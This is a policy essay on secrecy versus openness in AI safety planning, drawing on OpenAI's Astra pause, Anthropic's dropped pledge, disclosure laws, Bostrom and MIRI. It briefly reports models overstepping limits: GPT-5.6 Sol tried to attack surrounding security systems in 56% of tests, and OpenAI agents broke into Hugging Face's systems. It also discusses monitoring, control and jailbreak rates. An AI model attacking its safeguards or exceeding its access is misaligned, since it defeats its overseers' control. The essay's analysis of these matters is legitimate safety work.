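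Developers can also game a threshold by not declaring that they have crossed it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic gave this as a reason for changing its policy, because reaching a higher level would have obliged the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. If the threshold were secret, developers would have the same incentive, and outsiders could not notice an undeclared crossing.

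Secrecy is most useful for the security part of preparation. Even there, cryptographers since the 1880s have followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure when the enemy knows everything except the key. But AI safeguards are much easier to get past than ciphers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of the time, so about one attempt in twelve got past that layer of protection. Someone who knew exactly how the other layers worked would probably need fewer attempts to get past them too.

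### How nuclear plants divide it

American nuclear plants have had mostly public emergency plans since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators grade an emergency on a public four-step scale. Once instruments show a problem, they have 15 minutes to declare the emergency and another 15 to warn state and local authorities. Every year they send instructions to people living within about ten miles. Every two years they rehearse the plan with local authorities while federal officials evaluate them.

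Only a few details are kept secret, each for a specific reason. Organizers hide the exercise scenario from the people who will respond to it, because a rehearsed response would show little about their readiness. Plants also withhold details of how their guards would stop an armed attack, including the guards' positions, but this is not treated as a reason to keep the evacuation route secret.

AI developers' plans differ from nuclear plants' emergency plans in two ways. A regulator approves a nuclear plant's plan and can shut the plant, whereas an AI developer mostly writes its own plan, decides whether it has complied, and amends the plan when it likes. An AI model, unlike a reactor, can also learn from a published plan, because a description of how a company monitors its models can end up in the next model's training data. An AI plan therefore needs more secrecy around monitoring than a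 reactor plan does, and more outside authority over everything else.

### A plan for short notice

Google DeepMind's published approach assumes there may be little time to prepare. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so they want "anytime" measures, which a company could put in place quickly if it had to. They mostly choose measures that fit the way developers already train models. Other methods might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but it is unclear whether they would be ready in time.

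As one line of defense, a developer can treat the model as an untrusted insider. The developer limits what the model can access and monitors what it does, so that even a model with bad aims has trouble causing severe harm. Shah and colleagues suggest testing protections against human misuse by giving the testers extra advantages over a real attacker, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. A safeguard that withstands this testing doesn't depend on its design staying secret.

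Shah and colleagues also take seriously the feedback loop in which automated research speeds itself up, and they set no limit on how fast AI may improve in calendar time. But they assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not leap ahead while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Developers can then test their safeguards on each model before a somewhat stronger one arrives. Shah and colleagues think that if developers went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic work obsolete, the developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

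The approach could therefore cover a takeoff that lasted a few months and passed through a series of intermediate models, but not one enormous leap. A worst-case planner may feel that this leaves out the case she cares about most. Secrecy wouldn't help with that case, though, because nobody knows what to prepare for.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI publicly planned for the worse case before it needed to. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach "High", the lower of its two danger levels for cyberattacks.

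OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls its upper level "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that point until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the document before any of its models got that far. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, senior leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

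According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written in April 2025, the rewritten framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it mostly leaves open how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

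Eleven days later, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some training and testing of Astra already met the new rules, while a significant amount of other work remained on hold. OpenAI said monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

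In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. It judged its safeguards sufficient for release, with access to the most advanced cyber capabilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

The promise, read strictly, required more than this. Development of Astra slowed, and parts of it stopped, but OpenAI never reported a complete halt. The Framework update it had expected to make in advance was also late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the company was still rewriting the Framework, most of which dated from 2023.

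OpenAI could answer that it had promised to halt only until it specified adequate safeguards, and that it specified them within days. The wording allows that reading, but this leaves a gap in the promise. OpenAI published the declaration together with the finding that the safeguards were sufficient, so it never had a model that was formally declared Critical but lacked approved safeguards. Any company that controls both dates can arrange this. OpenAI does not seem to have hidden the problem to do so, since it made its suspicion public within a day.

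It is hard to say how much of the slowdown came from having a public plan. OpenAI said it slowed down partly because of the evidence about Astra and partly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. A private plan might have led to the same pauses, but outsiders could not have compared what OpenAI did with what it had promised. The announcements described the new controls in general terms, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, so they would give an attacker little help.

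Publishing who is responsible also has limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. Readers of the Framework could not tell whether it had. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from sealed research environments to use by employees, and another before release. With these reviews, less depends on when the company declares that a threshold has been crossed.

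### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's experience gives little reason to hope that publicity will hold a company to its word. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities exceeded what the company's safety procedures could handle.

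Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

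Anthropic's pledge was always weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the first version that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The company still let people keep believing the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund report that some of them lost trust in the company when it dropped the pledge. The two writers also reacted negatively at first, but came to think that admitting a limit is better than keeping a promise the company would not have honored.

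So the retreat was visible and had drawbacks for Anthropic, but they weren't enough to deter it. The company had to defend its reasoning in public, and in exchange it offered a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it would grade itself. It kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic also keeps earlier versions of the policy online and marked the changes in three further revisions by the end of May, so outsiders can follow what happens to the remaining commitments. If the pledge had been private, Anthropic could have retreated from it without outsiders knowing.

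When a company makes a commitment public, others can copy both the commitment and any later retreat from it, a risk that secrecy would have avoided. Many companies had modeled their policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will now treat its retreat as permission to weaken their own.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has built or is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case it will delay until its own are at least as good. OpenAI's rules let it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, but it must first confirm this rigorously, then say so publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

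These rules depend on what each company knows about the others. If every developer kept its safety plans private, Anthropic would rarely have the evidence that would oblige it to match them. The same problem arises in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Each side should hold back if it is confident enough that the other will, but a secret intention to hold back doesn't increase the other side's confidence.

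Public plans also let people compare companies. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said the company had switched roles with Anthropic, which had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic responded that its commitment to safe scaling had not changed. The comparison put mild pressure on Anthropic, and nobody could have made it if both companies' plans had been secret.

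### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe the kind of material they removed, justify the removal and keep the full text for five years. Nuclear plants divide public from confidential information in a similar way.

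New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In the European Union, developers that follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI report serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the authorities within two days, a major security breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen.

Those deadlines suit accidents when the world is changing at its usual speed. A takeoff that lasted ten days could be over before the California report was due. A sudden jump in capability also need not be an incident. If a model made research ten times faster and injured nobody, California might first learn of it from a quarterly summary. OpenAI published its notice about Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion, which is much closer to what a fast takeoff would require.

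The companies have also separated their legal duties from their larger promises. OpenAI offers California and the EU its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its promise to halt is in a different document, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own legal framework, but a promise to pause in a voluntary document probably carries no such penalty.

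OpenAI's legal framework also shows how a company can withhold more than it needs to. It outlines the stages of an incident response plan, from detecting a problem to reporting it, but gives no deadlines of the company's own and does not identify who can order a shutdown. Publishing the deadlines and job titles would barely help an attacker.

Domestic reports do not help when the danger is that another country will misread events. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Nuclear history offers a model for such a channel. Washington and Moscow publicly agreed on a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Anyone could read the rule about when to call, though the calls stayed private. An AI channel needs a comparable rule, because a government can't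 learn anything from the other side's silence unless it knows what that side has agreed to report.

### The case for private planning

The best argument for keeping a plan private is about rivals more than attackers. A company that publishes the conditions under which it would pause has told its competitors when they can overtake it. If it also publishes preparations for a takeoff lasting weeks, a foreign government may conclude that the company expects one soon and speed up its own program.

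Plans may also be better if they are private. People who expect lawyers and journalists to read a document tend to leave out the worst possibilities. A mistake in a public threshold can also become hard to fix. Anthropic stopped listing the exact controls it would need at future levels because it had found such lists too rigid, and a company can correct a private list without being accused of backsliding.

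A company can address the worry about candor by writing two versions of its report. Under Anthropic's policy, its board and most of its staff get the full risk report, and everyone else gets a public version. When the policy calls for outside review, the reviewers see nearly everything and publish their opinion, including whether the company's redactions were justified. The leading companies already say openly that they expect rapid progress, so hiding an emergency plan to avoid signaling a race would conceal only the reassuring information.

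The worry about being overtaken is more serious. Suppose there is a chance $q$ that a rival will match a pause it can see, that a matched pause is worth $m$, and that tipping off a rival who races on costs $c$. Announcing the pause is better than hiding it when

$$q\,m > (1-q)\,c$$

If the benefit of a matched pause is three times the harm from tipping off a rival that keeps racing, the company should announce its pause whenever $q$, the probability that the rival will match it, is above one quarter. A developer has some reason to keep quiet if its rival is certain to race. But hiding the pause removes any chance that the rival will stop in response, and a pause of any length is hard to hide from a competitor that watches release dates and recruits from the same pool of engineers.

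Some details should still be kept secret, including those of certain safety tests. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems when they faced very hard or impossible tasks. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, and Astra never did. If the details of such a test got into training data, a later model's clean record would be very weak evidence of safety. Monitoring rules and unrepaired flaws should also stay secret. These few secrets don't include who makes decisions, what gets stopped or whom to call.

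The claim that only a small part of preparation needs secrecy is therefore right about procedures, but much weaker for the evidence that triggers them, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's review showed. Readers of Anthropic's policy can learn what is supposed to happen once AI dramatically accelerates research, but not whether the company has reached that point. Only a reviewer with access to the evidence can check that. Version 3.0 of the policy requires such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that outsiders would need to assess the risk, and Anthropic itself judges whether both conditions are met.

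## The argument that secrecy slows the spread of dangerous AI

Anthropic redacted the evidence it had shown METR because it didn't want to help other developers go faster. This is the simplest form of the argument for secrecy, that the fewer developers have dangerous AI, the safer everyone should be.

The fullest analysis of the idea, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, dates from 2017, when the largest AI companies still regularly presented their latest work at public conferences. The paper gives the idea some support, but not enough to justify a group publishing nothing.

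### What a developer can keep secret

A developer can share some parts of its work and keep others secret. For example, it can publish its safety techniques but not its source code, or announce what its models can do without explaining how they do it.

| What a developer could disclose | What outsiders gain | How disclosure could add to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | They can inspect it and build on it | Rivals can copy it almost at once |
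| Scientific insight | Research goes faster, with less duplication | Rivals catch up, though they still have to do the engineering |
| Data | They can train and check similar systems | Much the same as code, plus harm to users' privacy |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder |
| Safety techniques | Other developers can use them, and experts can find faults | Little, unless they reveal how the system works |
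| Goals and governance | Rivals can see whether they would share in the benefits | Very little |

Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about goals. His main worry is openness about code and science.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considers papers and data less dangerous than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper. She also suggests that a developer could publish the code that defines a system's goals and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them. The public could then check the goals without being able to run the system. This would be harder with today's models, because their goals come from training on huge amounts of text and feedback and are not written in any short piece of code. A current list of technical information would also need to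 include a model's trained parameters, since anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

### Three premises

The secrecy defense needs three things to be true:

1. Publishing code and methods helps rivals catch up, so withholding them widens the leader's lead.
2. A wider lead gives the leader room to pause, or to accept a system that is safer but less capable.
3. The leader will use that room for safety.

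The argument for the first premise is that developers with the same algorithms differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. Bostrom expects a little extra openness to have only a modest effect on the overall speed of AI progress, but he worries that it would leave the leaders closer together at the end.

Secrecy does less to slow the spread if advanced AI is still far off, because whatever a developer publishes now will probably have spread by the final stage anyway. A developer could therefore start open and close later, as Sutskever proposed to his colleagues at OpenAI in 2016. But a developer that can close whenever it likes can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness.

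For the second premise, Bostrom imagines a developer with a working AI that needs six more months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. The developer couldn't have done this work earlier, because the method depends on the details of the finished system. A developer with a year's lead can finish the work, but one with a three-month lead may lose it to a rival that skips the work. When many developers are close to the front, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

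The same applies to safety measures that make a system worse at its job. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer in a close race could hardly choose it without falling behind. A developer with a large lead could accept the slower speed for a while, until researchers found a better method or governments agreed to block the launch of the unsafe version.

But secrecy can also slow the developer that practices it, because it gets less advice and fewer recruits. Let $L$ be its lead without secrecy, $D$ the delay that secrecy imposes on rivals, and $S$ the slowdown in its own work. Its lead is then

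$$L + D - S$$

Suppose a developer has a three-month lead, and secrecy delays its rivals by four months but slows its own work by two. Its lead grows to five months, which is still too short for the six months of control work, though the developer might manage a hurried version.

### The risk of a small group taking control

The lead that allows a developer to pause could also let it keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Bostrom counts this in favor of openness. He quotes Musk, who gave as a reason for founding OpenAI that if everyone has AI powers, no small set of people can have a superpower.

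The effect can also go the other way, depending on what holds AI back. In Bostrom's toy model, building the AI takes $k$ key ideas, and each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate of $r$ per year. Over $y$ years, a secretive group of $n$ researchers is more likely to succeed than one person working alone by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-e^{-rny}}{1-e^{-ry}}\right)^{k}$$

If each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of 0.1 per year, a group of ten working for five years is about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher if the AI takes one idea, and about 100 times as likely if it takes five. So large organizations have an enormous advantage when everyone works in secret. When everyone publishes, anyone could find the last missing idea, and a group's chance of finding it is roughly proportional to its size. Someone who fears that a giant company will take control therefore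 has some reason to favor openness, while someone who fears a lone inventor with plenty of computing power has some reason to favor secrecy.

Bostrom tentatively concludes that, for someone trying to reduce the risk to humanity's long-term survival, the political effects of openness are bad on balance. He worries about a world with many powerful AI developers and no way to coordinate them, especially if some new technology makes attack much easier than defense. His conclusion depends heavily on who is in the lead, because someone who distrusts the leading developer will find a close race less alarming than Bostrom does.

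### Whether the leader would use the time

Bostrom's example shows why a developer in a close race can't easily pause, but not that a developer with a large lead would. A company that is a year ahead can spend the year on control research, or on selling its product or trying to get two years ahead. Even a short period of exclusive knowledge can be very profitable, and investors may not want the company to spend it waiting.

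The leader also has to believe that the safety work is necessary. Bostrom points out that it is probably easier to fool oneself about an AI's safety than about its capabilities, because there are more chances to get objective feedback about capabilities. Developers can check whether a model has solved a mathematics problem, but good behavior in every test so far doesn't establish how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. Outsiders can correct this optimism, but secrecy keeps most of them out. A secretive developer may therefore have the six months it needs for safety work, with fewer people to point out that the work is necessary.

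Defenders of a secret project could reply that it can show its work to selected reviewers. Bostrom favors partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. This reply makes the third premise much more plausible, but it justifies hiding only code and methods, and only from rivals.

Another reply is that the people keeping the secret are unusually conscientious, so outside contributors would dilute their concern for safety. Bostrom accepts that this would be a reason for secrecy if true. But he adds in a note that most groups will probably think they are exceptionally altruistic and careful whether they are or not, so the argument "could easily support rationalizations".

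Finally, the leader has to know that it is ahead. If every developer hides its progress, a company with a one-year lead may think its nearest rival is two months behind and hurry unnecessarily. But openness about capabilities might not help. Bostrom cites a simple model he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which more transparency makes the race more dangerous on average, even if it reveals nothing about how to build the AI. A company that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to take less care over safety.

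The third premise has the least support of the three. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead is about as close as a company has come to putting that premise in writing, but Anthropic judges the evidence itself and has already dropped one such pledge. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up time for safety. Because the slowdown was public, though, it is weak evidence of what a developer would do if nobody outside knew what it had built.

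### MIRI's decision to stop publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, is the best-known group to adopt secrecy for safety reasons, though it had no frontier model to hide. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to the problem of publishing potentially dangerous work, and emphasized the fear that open publication could help someone build an uncontrolled superintelligence.

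That fear was only one of the five reasons MIRI gave:

- It was in a hurry to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.
- Its ideas were still too confused to be worth sharing widely. Nate Soares, its executive director, compared them to Michael Faraday's journals, which were much less useful to other scientists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later distilled from them.
- Its researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to write for outsiders or justify their intuitions to them.
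- Insights about alignment might help others build more capable AI, and researchers could think more freely when they didn't have to worry about this.
- Even when such worries turned out to be silly, it was better to examine them before publishing an idea than before mentioning it to a colleague.

Most of this reasoning is about productivity. MIRI's researchers reported that their brainstorming went further in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside the group.

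The research was meant to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a task, and to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train neural networks. Soares used two comparisons to explain why it was hard to know whether publishing this work would be safe. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It guards against rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, so if alignment theory was like that, MIRI should share it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If alignment theory was more like that, publishing it might speed up AI development years later, and nobody could tell in advance which ideas would do so.

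Soares added that the worry about capabilities matters less if AGI is close, because new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it. He wasn't willing to rely on this, since MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left.

Hiding a basic insight matters most when AGI is far away, because the insight may take a decade to exploit. Bostrom's view that secrecy matters most near the end applies to secrets such as source code, which a rival can use immediately. Given how quickly AI was progressing in late 2026, there was less reason to hide foundational theory than in 2018, and more reason to hide frontier developers' methods.

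MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. The policy would make it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback from scientists elsewhere and show donors that the work was worth funding. Delaying publication would also leave other people less time to build on the results and make them more likely to duplicate the work. MIRI still expected the policy to speed up its research significantly overall.

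### What became of the research

Two years later, progress was too slow, and Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some of its staff left, while others tried to rescue it or moved on to other experiments.

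The failure of MIRI's private research counts against its hope that working privately would speed things up. But ambitious research often fails when done openly too, Soares did not blame the secrecy, and nobody knows how the same project would have gone in public. The failure also doesn't show whether the policy kept useful ideas from AI developers, and outsiders can't judge that without seeing the ideas.

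It also left other researchers with little to learn from. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that, in some research areas, nobody really knows what MIRI tried, or how its attempts succeeded or failed. Someone else could spend years on an approach that MIRI had already found didn't work.

MIRI's earlier Agent Foundations research, which studied the theory of how an AI should reason about a world it is part of, produced well-known public results. In a discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser*, an employee, speaking personally, called the research a clear success and said many of its ideas had become foundational in the wider field. The comparison is only weak evidence for openness, because the two programs tackled different problems and the judgment comes from inside the organization.

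In 2023 MIRI changed direction, and by early 2024 it expected to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. They had also found politicians and the public more willing to take the danger seriously than they expected, especially after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their main goal became an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, though MIRI continued to do some research. They did not present the change as a judgment on secrecy, but a campaign for an international agreement has to share its arguments to persuade people.

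### Whether secrecy weakens the people who practice it

The best-known case against secrecy in technology comes from the Cold War. In his essay *The Weapon of Openness*, the Dartmouth engineering professor Kantrowitz (1989) argued that during a long peacetime rivalry, secrecy slows down the side that relies on it. He took the title from the physicist Niels Bohr, who had called openness a democracy's best weapon. According to The Conversation's *Open science to fight big threats like the nuclear bomb*, Bohr also foresaw that rival secret programs and the fear of new breakthroughs would drive a nuclear arms race. Critics now make a similar argument about AI.

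Kantrowitz holds that science advances by trying out ideas and eliminating errors. A new idea usually has to win support outside an organization before the people at the top will listen, and in a secret project it can't. People in a secret project can still correct ordinary mistakes, but they have much more trouble with what he calls "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics can challenge these errors at conferences and in journals, but in a secret project the argument turns into a political fight. Secrecy does the most harm when a project attempts a large advance, because the project then has many errors to find.

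He also thinks secrecy corrupts organizations. People use it to hide waste and failure, others see them get away with it, and the habit spreads. This takes time, so he makes an exception for emergencies, when a newly formed organization can use secrecy effectively for a short while.

Kantrowitz's most concrete evidence comes from cryptography. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians around the world, arguing that it would show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz observed that the NSA was assuming those countries' secret programs would miss what a few mathematicians working openly would find. He saw no reason to think America's own secret programs were better. He proposed running small open research programs alongside the secret ones, without access to the secret programs' results.

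Much of this applies to AI. Controlling a system smarter than its makers would be a very large advance, and a company's leaders may have strong reasons to want to believe that their model is safe enough to release. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly might welcome secrecy that slows a frontier developer. But if secrecy slows the developer more than it slows rivals, the developer's lead shrinks. And if a group does only safety research, secrecy slows the work that most needs to go faster.

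One reply is that private companies routinely develop products in secret and do very well. This reply holds up well for capabilities, because customers soon find out whether a product works, but it is less convincing for the safety of a future system that nobody has used yet.

It is also unclear whether the harms of secrecy keep growing, and Kantrowitz cites little evidence that they do. Intelligence agencies and defense contractors have worked secretly for decades without obviously collapsing. The NSA appears to have known about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. If the harms stay roughly constant, secrecy could remain worthwhile for as long as its benefits are larger.

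His exception for emergencies may help the case for secrecy more than either reply. A developer that closed its research only for the last few months before a fast takeoff might get most of the benefit of secrecy before the damage set in. His exception does not support secrecy lasting many years. In practice, it is hard to know when the emergency has begun. In 2026, for example, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether AI was already dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research.

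### Whether small groups can keep secrets

Some critics think that AI safety groups have a romantic idea of secrecy. They argue that once more than a few people know something interesting, a group can at best control how fast it spreads. A major government that wanted a small nonprofit's ideas could probably get them, and other researchers may discover them independently. Bostrom notes that staff and interns take ideas with them when they change jobs. He adds that many researchers want to publish, especially the most capable young ones, who gain most from showing what they can do. A frontier developer can compensate researchers for not publishing with pay that a nonprofit can't match.

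The critics also expect secrecy to harm a small group's allies more than its rivals. People who work on AI safety often learn from one another informally, across many organizations. If each of them has to work out what she may tell whom, useful ideas reach her colleagues late or not at all. A small group can't fix this by telling only the people who need to know, because it often doesn't know who they are. A large company or government program with the same idea can tell everyone who needs it through its internal channels.

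The case for secrecy does not depend on keeping ideas secret permanently. Most researchers who could use an idea do not work for an intelligence agency, and it may take a long time to reach them if nobody explains it to them. Selective sharing can also reduce the harm secrecy does to allies. MIRI wanted to keep the option of sharing its findings with other closed safety groups, or with groups committed to security and the common good, without releasing them to everyone.

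These replies are strongest when the secret is specific and large, such as a model's trained parameters, and the rival is a small company. They are much weaker when the secret is an idea that can be stated in one sentence and the rival is a government, as it would be in a race between states.

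## How long secrecy has delayed rivals in practice

The best historical evidence about how long an AI secret lasts concerns GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of Rethink Priorities case studies from late 2022, traces how the ability to build such models spread. It covers nine models, including GPT-3, and by Cottier's definition seven of them were similar to GPT-3 in design and roughly as capable or more so.

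DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 came out. Outsiders could not download the trained parameters of an equally good model until Meta released OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3, and even then researchers had to apply for access. Public access takes longer partly because a developer must first catch up and then give its model away.

DeepMind did not disclose Gopher until December 2021, so for a year outsiders could easily have thought DeepMind was further behind OpenAI than it was.

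### Hiding that it works and hiding how it works

Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper about four months earlier than it did, and that DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper about nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks the delays slowed the spread of such models significantly, though he didn't calculate by how much.

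He also estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have needed about six months to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. These laws describe how predictably language models improve with more computing power and data. His 90% interval runs from 1 to 18 months, so the effect could have been trivial or very large.

The evidence for this is thin. GPT-3 came about 11 months early by a weighted average of three rough estimates, which suggests that it surprised people. The general trend in training compute pointed to a model of that size 25 months later, and a version of the trend that allowed for unusually large models pointed to 2 months later. The third estimate came from a researcher who thought GPT-3 had sped up other laboratories by about a year. But DeepMind had started to scale up its own language models before GPT-3 appeared.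 A safety researcher there told Cottier that GPT-3 gave the effort an extra push.

Computing power was the main obstacle for everyone else, followed by a shortage of engineers who knew how to train such large models. Cottier estimates that computing cost $49 million for GPT-3, including trial runs, and $6 million for OPT-175B two years later. Much of the saving came from better chips. He was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind built in those two years involved a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million.

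Publicity about what GPT-3 could do did the most to speed up rivals' work on similar models, followed by sponsored computing power and then free training software. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips they needed, but they hadn't realized how useful such a model would be or how reliably making it bigger would improve it. Excitement grew further after the paper came out, when people with access to GPT-3 started posting examples of what it could do.

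Cottier's guesses about particular disclosures point the same way:

| What outsiders could learn | Estimated help to them (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| That GPT-3 and the scaling laws work, from the papers | 6 months for the next developer (1 to 18) |
| The code OpenAI used for training | 2 months for EleutherAI, an independent research collective (1 to 6); 2 weeks for Meta (1 to 6 weeks) |
| The settings OpenAI chose for training | 8% of the computing cost of a copy (1% to 20%) |

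Hiding that something works may therefore delay rivals more than hiding how it works. The two effects are hard to separate, because the papers that showed GPT-3 worked also described much of its design. But if this is even roughly right, it weakens the argument for secrecy, because a company that wants customers can't hide its model's abilities for long, and those abilities are also what governments and the public most need to know about.

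Secrecy can also prompt others to share more. When OpenAI let people use GPT-3 only through its own servers, EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience (the research collaboration that built the BLOOM model) responded by making large models more widely available. Meta's researchers complained that restricted access was holding back work on problems such as bias.

### How quickly rivals matched o1

In Cottier's cases developers usually published their methods, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a leader keeps its methods secret. OpenAI's o1 is a better test. OpenAI released a preview of it on September 12, 2024, as the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published impressive scores and said that it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, so rivals knew that the approach worked. But they had to work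 out how to do it themselves, because OpenAI didn't publish the details of its method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 reached several benchmark scores that o1-preview had reached first, and *How Far Behind Are Open Models* puts the lag at 4.3 months. In a stricter comparison, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined several tests from the period into one score and found R1 still 12 points behind o1. An improved version of R1 closed that gap in May 2025, for a lag of 8.5 months.

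OpenAI's lead lasted between four and nine months, even though it had kept the method secret. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Epoch compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others put much more effort into doing it.

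o1's hidden method spread faster than GPT-3's mostly published one. The likely reason is cost. Epoch's estimate for R1's training compute is about a tenth of its (admittedly speculative) estimate for o1, so a rival that understood the idea could afford to try it.

### The lag in 2026

Several organizations now measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models that companies keep on their own servers. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of the index that measures hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a leading Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

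| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
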